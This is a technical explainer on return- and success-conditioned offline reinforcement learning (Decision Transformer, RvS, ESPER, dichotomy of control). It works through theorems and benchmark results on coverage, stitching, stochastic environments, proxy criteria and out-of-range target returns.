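Researchers have used the same idea in language models, with a label for quality in place of a return. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained a model on both correct and incorrect answers to programming problems. They labeled each answer as correct or incorrect in the problem description, and at test time they always used the "correct" label. This label and an extra training task, predicting whether an answer was correct, together raised the share of problems solved from about 7 percent to 11 percent when the model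 wrote 1,000 programs per problem. With a million programs, the share rose only from about 22 percent to 23 percent. AlphaCode discards programs that fail the example tests, which probably makes the label less important when there are many programs to choose from.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labeled sentences or lines of code as good or bad during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They tested how well small models avoided toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Asking the models for good text reduced unwanted output up to tenfold, with little loss of general ability. This method also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by a correction stage.

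In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took this further by marking harmful passages with a tag and steering the model away from continuations for which it predicted that tag. The full method, which also used filtered and rewritten training text, cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, so the whole reduction can't be credited to the tag.

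## When does asking for a high return produce the best policy?

Asking for a high return has had very different results. It produced shortest paths on Chen and colleagues' map, raised the average at the fork from 5 coins to 6 when 8 was possible, and failed almost completely in the larger AntMaze mazes. A theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues helps explain the difference. It limits how far a return-conditioned model can fall short of the requested return, provided the model has learned the conditional probabilities in its data exactly.

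### Three conditions

Suppose that an episode lasts H steps and that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H. Write f(s) for the target return in state s, and f(s₁) for the user's request in the starting state. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes end with the return the user requests there.
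- *Near determinism*: every action in every state has one normal result (a reward and a next state), and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- *A consistent target*: the target falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′), where s′ is the next state. The Decision Transformer's subtraction does this automatically.

The average shortfall is then at most

**E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².**

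J(π_f) is the average return that the model earns, and E[f(s₁)] is the average request over all starting states.

If one step in 10,000 has an unusual result, episodes last ten steps, and a tenth of the recorded episodes reach the target, the shortfall is at most 0.0001 × 12 × 100 = 0.12, out of a possible 10. If only one episode in a thousand reaches the target, the bound is 10.02, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. The bound divides by α because, when few episodes reach the target, lucky accidents may account for many of them, and the model then copies actions that usually turn out worse. It includes H² because an accident can happen at any of the H steps and can reduce the return by up to H.

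If chance plays no part after the start, ε is zero and the shortfall disappears. The same actions from the same starting state then always earn the same return. The conditioned model produces only action sequences that reached the target in the data, so it reaches the target again. It is optimal if the user asks for the best possible return from each starting state and the data contain that return. The starting state can still vary at random, which suits many robot tasks. If chance plays a small part after the start, a suitable target still brings the model within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best policy.

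*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* proves a similar result for versions of the method that keep training on new episodes they generate. These versions come close to the best policy if the environment is close enough to deterministic. The coin game is far from deterministic, so neither result helps there.

### When the best episodes are too rare

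With ε = 0, any α above zero is enough in theory, but real datasets are finite. If the requested return occurs in one episode in a billion, a million episodes will probably not include it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in which this happens even though the game is deterministic. Here is a 20-step version.

The first step is a choice between two roads, and the recorded players take each road half the time. On the good road, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the players choose it only 10 percent of the time. On the poor road, the right action earns half a point per step, and they choose it 50 percent of the time. After the first wrong action on either road, a player earns nothing more. The best policy takes the good road and earns 19 points, while the most a player can earn on the poor road is 9.5.

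| Requested return | Recorded episodes with that return | Model takes the good road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 | 42% |
| 3 | 1 in 230 | 10% |
| 9 | 1 in 1 million | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1 in 22 billion | 100% |
| 19 | 1 in 20 billion billion | 100% |

Earning 3 points takes three right actions in a row on the good road, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six in a row on the poor road, with probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Most players who ended with 3 points had therefore taken the poor road, and a request for 3 points usually sends the model there. Raising the request makes this worse until it passes 9.5, which only the good road can reach. Returns that high are so rare that even one example takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for H = 20. (A request for 0 points does favor the good road at the first step, but the model then always picks the wrong action.)

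Q-learning needs far less data here because it learns from single steps. The right action on the good road occurs in about one episode in 20. From one such step, Q-learning can learn that the action earns a point and leaves the player on the good road. It can then work backward to calculate that the road is worth 1 point with one step left, 2 with two steps left, and so on up to 19. No recorded episode has to contain the whole series of right actions, because the player's situation is the same after one right action as after ten, and so what is learned from one recorded step applies to all of them.

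The dynamic programming guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison assumes that the network can represent the result of every value update, which is harder to judge than whether it can fit recorded actions. Under their bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes for return conditioning and 32 times as many for the practical dynamic programming algorithm they compare it with. But the return-conditioning bound also divides by α, which outweighs everything else in a case like the two roads. Imitating only the best episodes has the same weakness, since the share worth keeping can be as small as α.

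### The ring of fire

To test whether coverage matters for neural networks in practice, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a flat surface with a goal region in the middle. They recorded 100 episodes of 400 steps each, using a random walk that drifted toward the top right, and scored these recordings under three reward rules.

The dense rule gave a reward of 1 inside the goal and gradually less farther from it. The sparse rule gave 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. The "ring of fire" rule added a reward of −1 in a band around the goal. The band covered a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the band and ended with a negative return. Positive returns were possible but extremely unlikely.

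Under the ring-of-fire rule, neither the Decision Transformer nor RvS, the simple network of Emmons and colleagues, learned to earn a positive return. Both also struggled under the sparse rule, though less badly, because a positive return at least meant that the walk had reached the goal. Both did well under the dense rule, although Implicit Q-Learning did better. The recorded movements were the same under all three rules, so the rules differed only in how well the returns separated good behavior from bad. Actions in the AntMaze simulations also have no random effects, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failures there to poor coverage and the need for stitching.

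### Joining parts of different episodes

Coverage can be zero even when the data contain every step of the best route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that resembles a building with two entrances. Players who enter from the north reach a dead end half the time and a hall the other half. In the hall, they always take the exit that earns nothing. Players who enter from the south go straight to the hall and take the exit that earns 1 point.

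A player at the north entrance should go to the hall and take the winning exit. Q-learning would find this route by combining the two recorded steps. But nobody who entered from the north ever earned a point, so the exact model is undefined there for a request of 1. With a request of 0, the model goes to the hall half the time, and then takes the losing exit because the target is still 0.

Switching the request from 0 to 1 in the hall would give the model a 50 percent chance of success, but this breaks the consistency condition. It also wouldn't work for a model that uses the history, such as the Decision Transformer, because nobody who came from the north took the winning exit.

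Liu and colleagues identify consistency as part of the problem. A consistent target always matches the remainder of some recorded episode, so in a deterministic setting the exact model can't beat the best recorded episode from its starting state. They prove that resetting the target in each state to the highest return recorded from there does at least as well as any consistent target. In the building example, their rule makes the switch from 0 to 1.

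It doesn't fix the two-road game. Among 1,000 recorded episodes, the longest run of right actions would typically be about nine on the poor road, worth 4.5 points, and two or three on the good road. The highest recorded return would therefore still lead the model to the poor road. Liu and colleagues also describe a multi-step version that can find the best policy the recorded actions allow, a task that had previously required dynamic programming.

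Neural networks generalize between similar situations, so they might stitch where the exact formula can't. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by adding a wall to the moving-point task. In the easier dataset, some episodes went upward from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods, while the Decision Transformer, which uses the history, kept going up. When the data also included episodes that went right from the start, RvS failed too. This suggests that in the easier case RvS had followed the usual behavior until it reached states where the request could guide it.

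Another test, in *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022), used a 6-by-6 grid where each move loses 10 points and reaching the goal earns 100. The best of the 100 random episodes in the data had a return of −10, and the best possible return is 50. Conservative Q-Learning earned 40 and the Decision Transformer 15.9, counting each run's best score during training. The Decision Transformer's score is well above −10, so it did more than repeat its best episode, although Yamagata and colleagues present the result as a failure to stitch. The failure was clearer on Hopper data with the best episodes removed, where the Decision Transformer never beat the best remaining episode, while Conservative Q-Learning generally did.

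Training on the outcomes of whole episodes doesn't always prevent stitching. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes around a grid. In one test, one of the three boxes was always in place during training, and the agents then had to move all three. Most whole-episode methods did about as well as the single-step methods, and larger networks narrowed the remaining difference. In another test, the agents had to combine two familiar moves into a diagonal one. Single-step Q-learning did best, but its success rate also fell to zero with four boxes. These agents collected their own data and learned to estimate values, so the results apply only indirectly to return-conditioned models.

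### What success conditioning optimizes

The results above compare a model with the requested return or the best policy. Russo compares it with the policy behind the data instead. The analysis concerns success conditioning, where the request is a yes-or-no criterion. Write V(s) for the behavior policy's success rate from state s, and Q(s, a) for its success rate after action a in that state. In these symbols, the success-conditioned policy from the first section is

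π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

An action whose success rate is 20 percent above the average for that state becomes 20 percent more likely.

Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution to a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods look for the greatest first-order improvement. This is the estimated gain from choosing differently in the states the old policy visits, assuming that the old policy takes over again after each new choice. The estimate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, so these methods limit the distance between the two. Here the measure is the chi-squared distance:

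χ² = Σ (π₊(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s), summed over the actions.

Trust-region methods such as TRPO and PPO let the user limit how far the policy moves, but in success conditioning the data determine the limit. This limit is the *action-influence*, which measures how much the choice of action affects success. It is the variance of Q(s, a) over the behavior policy's choices, divided by V(s)². The theorem adds up the distances and the influences over the states that successful episodes visit.

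Russo also shows that the relative first-order improvement, the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies, and the action-influence are equal to one another in every state. The fork can be used to check this. If a game counts as a success when it ends with 10 coins, the success rate is 20 percent on the left, 60 percent on the right, and 30 percent overall. Conditioning on success changes the probability of going left from 0.75 to 0.5 and the probability of going right from 0.25 to 0.5.

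- The success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a relative improvement of 1/3.
- The chi-squared distance is 0.25²/0.75 + 0.25²/0.25 = 1/3.
- The action-influence is (0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3²) / 0.3² = 1/3.

Each action's probability changes by the same percentage by which its success rate differs from the average. The three quantities are equal because each is the average of that percentage squared.

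The squaring explains why the two slot machines in the first section gave such a small improvement. Their success rates, 0.495 and 0.505, are each 1 percent away from the average of 0.5, so the action-influence is 0.01² = 0.0001, and the success rate rises by that fraction, from 0.5 to 0.50005. The equality also lets a user check for such a small improvement without playing any new episodes, by comparing the success-conditioned model's probabilities with a plain clone's in states from the recorded successful episodes. If the probabilities are nearly the same, the success-conditioned model has improved very little.

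The chi-squared distance heavily penalizes favoring rare actions because it divides by their old probability. Russo proves that under a fixed limit on this distance, an action's probability can rise from δ to at most a constant times √δ. If the limit is 1 and the old policy took an action once in 10,000 times, the new policy can take it at most about 1 percent of the time. With the same limit on the KL divergence, another common measure of the distance between policies, that probability could reach about 16 percent.

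However, success conditioning doesn't have a fixed limit. If the rare action always succeeds and everything else succeeds once in 1,000 times, the action-influence is about 82, and the rare action's probability rises to 9 percent. The formula for π₊ does limit the increase. No action can become more than 1/V(s) times as likely, since Q(s, a) is at most 1. For example, if half of the recorded episodes from a state already succeed, no action's probability can more than double there.

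### What "cannot degrade performance" assumes

Russo concludes that exact success conditioning "cannot degrade performance". The relative increase in the success rate from each state is at least the action-influence at that state. If the action-influence is zero in every state, the success rate stays the same. This result depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the conditioning is exact, but a real model has limited data and an imperfect fit. If the data mix several players, the state may also have to include the history, because earlier moves can reveal who is playing. When actions have no random effects, the model's success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which the model's loss on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible loss. An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. The same bound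 applies to the slot machines because there is only one decision, but it guarantees an improvement there only if Δ is below 5 billionths.

The second assumption is that the criterion matches the user's goal. Russo describes a criterion that exactly matches the goal of high average return. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. At the fork, a game with 5 coins would count as a success half the time. The model would then go right 40 percent of the time and earn 5.6 coins on average. Asking for exactly 10 coins does better here, with an average of 6, but such criteria have no guarantee for average return and can lower it by favoring lucky outcomes.

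### Improvement over the data and distance from the best policy

The two analyses agree where they overlap. If success means reaching the requested return, α in the first theorem is the behavior policy's success rate from the start. Suppose there is a single decision, and each action either always succeeds or always fails. If α is 0.01, the action-influence is (1 − α)/α = 99, so the success rate rises from 1 percent to 100 percent. The first theorem gives the same result, because ε = 0 and there is no shortfall.

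Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the model with the best policy, while Russo compares it with the average in the data. In the slot machine example, achieving one hundredth of the possible gain is a poor result by the first standard but an improvement by the second. In the two-road game, a model asked for 3 points earns exactly 3 every time, which is about ten times the average in the data but less than a sixth of what the best policy earns.

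Chen and colleagues' statement that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions" is true only under strong conditions. The model does find the best first-order change to the recorded behavior within a limit determined by the data, and repeating the process can improve the policy further. Brun and Sun prove that exact success conditioning, applied repeatedly, approaches the best policy that uses only actions the original policy already takes, though it may do so slowly.

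## Why can asking for a high return lead to gambling?

A return-conditioned model can repeat the choices in a high-return episode, but not the luck. At each step, the probability of what happened in an episode that reached the target splits into two parts:

P(action | history, target) × P(reward and next state | history, action, target)

The model learns the first part. At test time the environment determines the second, and the target doesn't affect it. In the recorded fork games that ended with 10 coins, the left road always paid 10, but a player who takes it in a new game gets 10 only one time in five. The near-determinism condition in the last section limits how large this mismatch can be.

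### A sure reward and two gambles

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reduces the problem to a single decision with three actions. A safe action always earns 1. Gamble A earns 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, and gamble B is worse on average. The recorded player chose each action a third of the time.

| Action | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Average reward | Model's choice when asked for 1 |
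|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Gamble A | 1/2 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Gamble B | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Half of the episodes earn exactly 1, so the Bayes formula gives gamble A a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3. The model then earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. That is better than a plain clone, which would average about −2.2, but always taking the safe action would earn 1.

More data only makes the estimates of the same proportions more precise. Episodes in which gamble A lost 6 don't match a request for a return of 1, so they never count against the gamble. After training on 100,000 recorded steps, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which averages each action's wins and losses, earned the full 1.

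### Can a different target fix it?

Asking for a high return can lead a model to choose a risky action over one that earns more on average. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1 percent chance of earning 100 and another always earns 10. A model asked for 100 chooses the first action, because only that action can earn 100, and earns 1 on average, whereas a model asked for 10 chooses the second.

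Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where requesting a high return gives worse results than requesting none. The first action earns 10 or −10 with equal chances, and the second earns 6 or 4. If the data contain both actions equally often, a plain clone averages 2.5. A model asked for 10, the highest return in the data, always selects the first action and averages 0. Villaflor and colleagues were concerned with self-driving cars, where the same turn at an intersection can succeed or end in a crash depending on what other drivers do. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, also found that imitating actions based on the outcomes they led to doesn't necessarily improve a policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some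 assumptions.

A lower target works in both examples, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case where no target works. Suppose a good slot machine pays 1 coin 90 percent of the time and a bad one does so 10 percent of the time. The recorded player used the good machine in 10 percent of plays. The return is always 0 or 1, so the data support only those two targets.

- When asked for 1, the model uses each machine half the time, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. It earns 0.5 on average.
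- When asked for 0, it uses the good machine about 1 percent of the time and earns about 0.11.

Always using the good machine would earn 0.9. Asking for a return of 1 does improve on the recorded average of 0.18, and repeating the process with fresh data raises the average to 0.82 after a second round and 0.89 after a third. This agrees with Brun and Sun's convergence result, which holds even when chance affects the outcomes, as long as the measure of success matches the goal.

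Chance can also weaken the user's control. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) tested five requests around the median throughput and found no clear correlation between requested and achieved throughput. The rules that generated the data also made random choices, which seemed to matter more than the randomness in the system, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test the effect of luck.

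### Which outcomes can a user reliably request?

Paster and colleagues proved a general condition. Suppose the model has learned the conditional probabilities exactly and has access to the full history. It will then always achieve a requested outcome that occurs in the data if and only if, at every step,

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, target).

Knowing that an episode reached the target must not help predict what the environment did next. If this condition holds, the environment behaves at test time as it did in the selected episodes, so copying their actions is enough to reach the target.

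In a deterministic environment, the history and the action determine the next state, so every recorded outcome passes the test. In the gambling example, the outcome "the player took the safe action" also passes, but a return of 1 fails because it reveals that gamble A paid off.

An earlier version of the theorem also covered models given only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in a deterministic environment. A player makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the requested outcome is that they match. In the episodes where they match, 0 and 1 are equally common. A model that isn't given its first choice therefore picks the second at random and fails half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require the full history, though they report that models without it worked well in practice.

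### ESPER: asking for an average return

The return of a single episode usually fails this condition, but the average return of a suitable group of episodes can meet it. Paster and colleagues based a method called ESPER on this idea. ESPER first sorts the episodes into clusters, using a neural network trained with two objectives. The cluster label should help one network predict the player's actions, but it should not help another network predict the next state. Without the first objective, putting every episode in a single cluster would satisfy the second.

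ESPER then calculates the average return in each cluster and trains a Decision Transformer with that average in place of the episode's own return. Ideally, the clusters at the fork would be the two roads, with average returns of 4 and 8. Asking for 8 would then make the model take the right-hand road every time and earn 8, whereas asking for 10 earned only 6.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling example, Connect Four, and a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that when it should play in the rightmost column, it has a 20 percent chance of playing elsewhere. Half the data come from a nearly perfect player, and the other half from a player that only stacks pieces on the right, which works only if the opponent fails to block. In 2048, new tiles appear at random, and the player earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible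 average return is 1 in all three tasks.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful. The paper's table lists 0.80, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, and a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. Some drop in performance is expected in any case. If the stacking player wins one game in five and the other player wins almost every game, about one in six recorded wins comes from stacking, and a model asked to win imitates those games too.

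In the game 2048, training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5 percent of them did not improve the return-conditioned model, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested ones. ESPER also loses little performance in environments without randomness, where each episode ideally forms its own cluster and the method becomes ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER's scores average 64.2, against 62.7 for the Decision Transformer in the same comparison.

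The method needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and its two opposing objectives make training sensitive to the settings. Yang and colleagues add that it ignores randomness in the rewards. They also note that two clusters with very different behavior can have the same average return, so asking for that average mixes them.

### Later remedies

Yang and colleagues' method, dichotomy of control, replaces the return with a learned summary of the rest of the episode. Training penalizes the summary for containing any information about a future reward or state that the history and the latest action don't already give. At test time, the program draws many summaries, a second network estimates the average return for each, and the policy follows the one with the highest estimate. If training succeeds perfectly, that estimate equals the average return the policy achieves.

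With 1,000 recorded plays of two slot machines like the ones above, dichotomy of control came close to the best possible score, while return conditioning chose both machines equally often. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid where the player sometimes slips sideways. When 30 percent of the recorded moves were random, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer. At 70 percent, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, while dichotomy of control performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of control does not solve the stitching problem.

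Villaflor and colleagues train one model of the driver and another of the surrounding traffic, then search for the behavior with the best worst-case result. In their example, the search selects the second action, whose worst result is 4 instead of −10. Yang and colleagues object that the learned description of the driver's behavior can still contain information about chance events.

Another approach is to estimate values, which handles chance well because it averages over random outcomes. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) conditions on an action's *advantage*, its estimated average return minus the average for that state. At the fork, the recorded average is 5, so left has an advantage of −1 and right has +3. A request for +3 always selects the right-hand road. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) extends value estimates to competitive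 games, relabeling recorded episodes in a way that allows for random transitions.

### Thresholds and faulty measures

Russo's guarantee that success conditioning can't make a policy worse covers only the success rate. In Villaflor and colleagues' example, asking for a return of 10 raised the chance of earning 10 but lowered the average return from 2.5 to 0. "Earned exactly 10" is a *proxy reward*, a measured score that stands in for the real goal, here a high average return.

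Russo compares such a proxy with the faithful criterion from the last section, which counts an episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In each state,

**gain from proxy / gain from faithful criterion = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation.**

Both gains are first-order improvements in the true goal. I is the action-influence under the faithful criterion and Ĩ is the action-influence under the proxy, so the square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions. The correlation, which can be negative, measures whether the actions that do well on the proxy also do well on the true goal.

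Two earlier examples show both factors at work:

| | Fork, "10 coins" | Villaflor and colleagues, "return of 10" |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, √(Ĩ / I) | 1.67 | 5 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Gain from faithful criterion | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gain from proxy | 1.0 | −2.5 |

At the fork, asking for 10 coins beats the faithful criterion because it exaggerates a real difference between the roads. In the other example, the proxy separates the actions five times as sharply but ranks them in the wrong order, so it loses five times as much as the faithful criterion gains.

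The same formula covers measurement errors. Suppose a broken counter at the fork reports success in 80 percent of games on the left and 60 percent on the right. The model would then go right 20 percent of the time instead of 25, and its average would fall from 5 coins to 4.8. Such errors matter even where luck plays no part. Russo notes that text generation is deterministic, since adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text, but a language model trained on "successful" answers still depends on how well the grader recognizes success. (A later section considers what this means for safety.)

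### A hundred slot machines

Russo illustrates the effect of a threshold with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine ordinary machines average 0.5 but usually pay close to 0 or 1. One special machine averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The recorded player uses all the machines equally, and a play counts as a success if its payout exceeds the threshold.

The ordinary machines vary in how extreme their payouts are. If they all had the middle shape in Russo's range, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, the results would be:

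| Criterion | Success rate, ordinary machine | Success rate, special machine | Plays on special machine | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded data) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful | 50% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Above 0.95 | 14% | 25% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Above 0.98 | 9% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.502 |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 helps because the special machine still reaches it on almost every play, while the ordinary machines usually don't. The gain over the recorded data is more than twice the gain from the faithful criterion. At 0.98, the special machine's steady payouts make it less likely than an ordinary machine to reach the threshold, so the model favors the ordinary machines and earns less than the recorded player did.

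In Russo's version, the correlation weakens more gradually, because a high threshold also favors the most volatile of the ordinary machines over the others. A user who sees only which plays passed can't tell where the harm begins, because that requires knowing each machine's average payout, including the plays that failed.

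## What happens when the requested return is higher than any in the data?

The Bayes formula is undefined for a return that no recorded episode reached. The training loss doesn't determine how the model responds to a request for that return either, because it only adds up prediction errors over recorded combinations of state, return and action. Yang and Zhang use this in a proof, where the imitation part of their loss is zero above the highest return in the data. Two networks can therefore fit the data equally well and still respond to such a request in completely different ways.

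The fork shows how widely networks can differ on such requests. The exact model goes right 0, 25 and 50 percent of the time when asked for 0, 5 and 10 coins, and these three points lie on a straight line. When asked for 15 coins, a network that continues the line goes right 75 percent of the time and earns 7 on average. Another network might still go right half the time and average 6, and a third might always go left and average 4. All three reproduce the recorded games perfectly, but none averages 15 coins. The best possible average is 8, which the first network reaches when asked for 20 because it then always goes right.

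Experiments have found models that behave like each of these networks. The plateau and the collapse are well documented, but there is little evidence of real extrapolation.

### The target-return sweep

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range on four Atari games and on the medium-replay data for the walking robots. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task, and on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d they matched almost perfectly over part of the range. On Seaquest, the Decision Transformer obtained a higher return than any episode in its data when given a higher target, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate.

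The tables in the Decision Transformer paper make its Seaquest result less convincing. In the main comparison, the requested return was 1,450 points, which the paper describes as about five times the highest return in the dataset, so that highest return was near 290. The Decision Transformer scored 1,129, but the plain clone, which receives no request, scored 969. In Qbert, the request was 2,500, again about five times the dataset's maximum, and the Decision Transformer scored 2,216 to the clone's 2,464. So a model doesn't need a high request to beat the best recorded episode in these games.

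It is also strange for a clone to score more than three times as much as the best episode it learned from. Atari learning programs commonly clip every reward to at most 1 during training, so the recorded returns and the test scores may be on different scales. If so, the Seaquest result might not involve extrapolation.

The 6-by-6 grid from an earlier section is a cleaner example, because the Decision Transformer clearly beat its best recorded episode there. Even so, the gain may have come from loose generalization between episodes rather than from the size of the requested return.

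The runs on the medium robot data look like a plateau. Chen and colleagues set the targets by expert performance, or half of it for HalfCheetah:

| Robot | Requested return | Request on the D4RL scale | Decision Transformer | Plain clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | 51 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| Hopper | 3,600 | 111 | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 109 | 74.0 | 77.3 |

The returns requested for Hopper and Walker2d are higher than an expert's average, so they were almost certainly higher than any in the medium data. The return requested for HalfCheetah probably was too. Yet the model did only about as well as the clone.

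### Why a simpler network can collapse

A plateau is a fairly good outcome, because the return a model earns can also drop when the request is too high. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the Decision Transformer with the feed-forward network RvS by varying the requested return on the three Walker2d datasets. On the medium-replay data, where most episodes earn little, RvS's return followed the request up to about the best recorded return and then dropped quickly. RvS held steady on the other two datasets, and the Decision Transformer held steady on all three.

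They also requested the expert's return on every dataset. On HalfCheetah, RvS scored 16.2 with the medium data and −0.4 with medium-replay, which is slightly worse than random behavior. The Decision Transformer scored 42.5 and 34.5 on the same two datasets. But on Hopper medium-replay, RvS did better, scoring 87.7 to the Decision Transformer's 56.4.

Liu and colleagues tested RvS with three fixed requests, set at 70, 90 and 110 percent of the way from random to expert performance:

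| Dataset | 70% | 90% | 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopper medium | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| Walker2d medium | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

Requesting a higher return improves performance when the data include expert episodes. Without them, it makes little difference on Walker2d and greatly reduces performance on HalfCheetah. A user who doesn't know what the data contain can't tell which result to expect.

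Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer is steadier than RvS because it receives the return and the state as separate entries, so its attention layers can give an unfamiliar return almost no weight. RvS receives both as one input and can't separate them in this way. To test this explanation, they built a Decision Transformer that joins each state and its return into a single entry. Its performance depended strongly on the requested return and fell quickly when that return was out of range, as RvS's had.

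RvS's input may make the collapse worse. It is the requested return not yet earned, divided by the number of steps left, so it grows when the robot falls behind the request. Suppose the user asks HalfCheetah for 6,000 points in 1,000 steps and the robot earns 5 points per step. The input starts at 6 and rises to 15 with 100 steps left, 105 with 10 steps left, and 1,005 at the last step. This can't be the whole cause, because the Decision Transformer with joined entries degrades too, even though it doesn't divide by the remaining steps.

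Nguyen and colleagues propose to remedy this by giving the network training examples for out-of-range requests. They take the episodes with the top 5 percent of returns and raise the attached returns until the initial one is at least as high as the best in the data. They then penalize the network for departing from the recorded actions, so it learns to respond to any very high request by acting as in the best episodes. They also make high-return episodes appear more often in training, without removing the others.

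Together, the two changes raised RvS's average over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets from 64.6 to 76.5, and its HalfCheetah medium-replay score from −0.4 to 40.4. The penalty prevented the collapse. On HalfCheetah medium, RvS scored 40.7 with only the penalty and 4.0 with only the extra weight on good episodes. Applying the penalty to all episodes hurt performance on Walker2d medium-replay, because the network also learned to respond to high requested returns with poor actions.

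A simpler precaution is to cap every request at the best recorded return, though the request still needs some tuning. On Walker2d, RvS did best when asked for 80 percent of that return on the medium data and 100 percent on the other two datasets.

### Why some models ignore the request

Being able to ignore the requested return protects a model from absurd requests, but it can also lead the model to ignore sensible ones. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) examined a Decision Transformer trained on medium-replay data for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Attention weights determine how much each entry contributes to a prediction, and they add up to one, so more weight on states leaves less for returns. In the first attention layer, states received most of the weight and returns very little. The return-to-go fell at a nearly constant rate and ended far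 below zero for every target, so the robot earned much more than the user had asked for.

Their model, RADT, keeps the returns in a separate sequence. One added layer can attend only to returns, so none of its weight can go to states or actions. Another rescales each state and action vector by numbers computed from the return-to-go at that step. Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced requests, running from the bottom 5 percent of recorded returns to the top 5 percent. Here are some of the average errors, on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100:

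| Dataset | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Hopper medium | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

On HalfCheetah medium, both models had an average error above 28.6, which is what a model would get if it ignored the request and always landed in the middle of the range. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven spread of returns in that dataset. Changing the architecture can't fully solve this problem, because when returns barely vary, they are of little use for predicting which action the recorded player took.

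This also helps reconcile the results with the sweep by Chen and colleagues, who found a close match on HalfCheetah. For their robot tasks, they used medium-replay data, which mix poor and better play, and the Decision Transformer's error on that HalfCheetah dataset is small here too.

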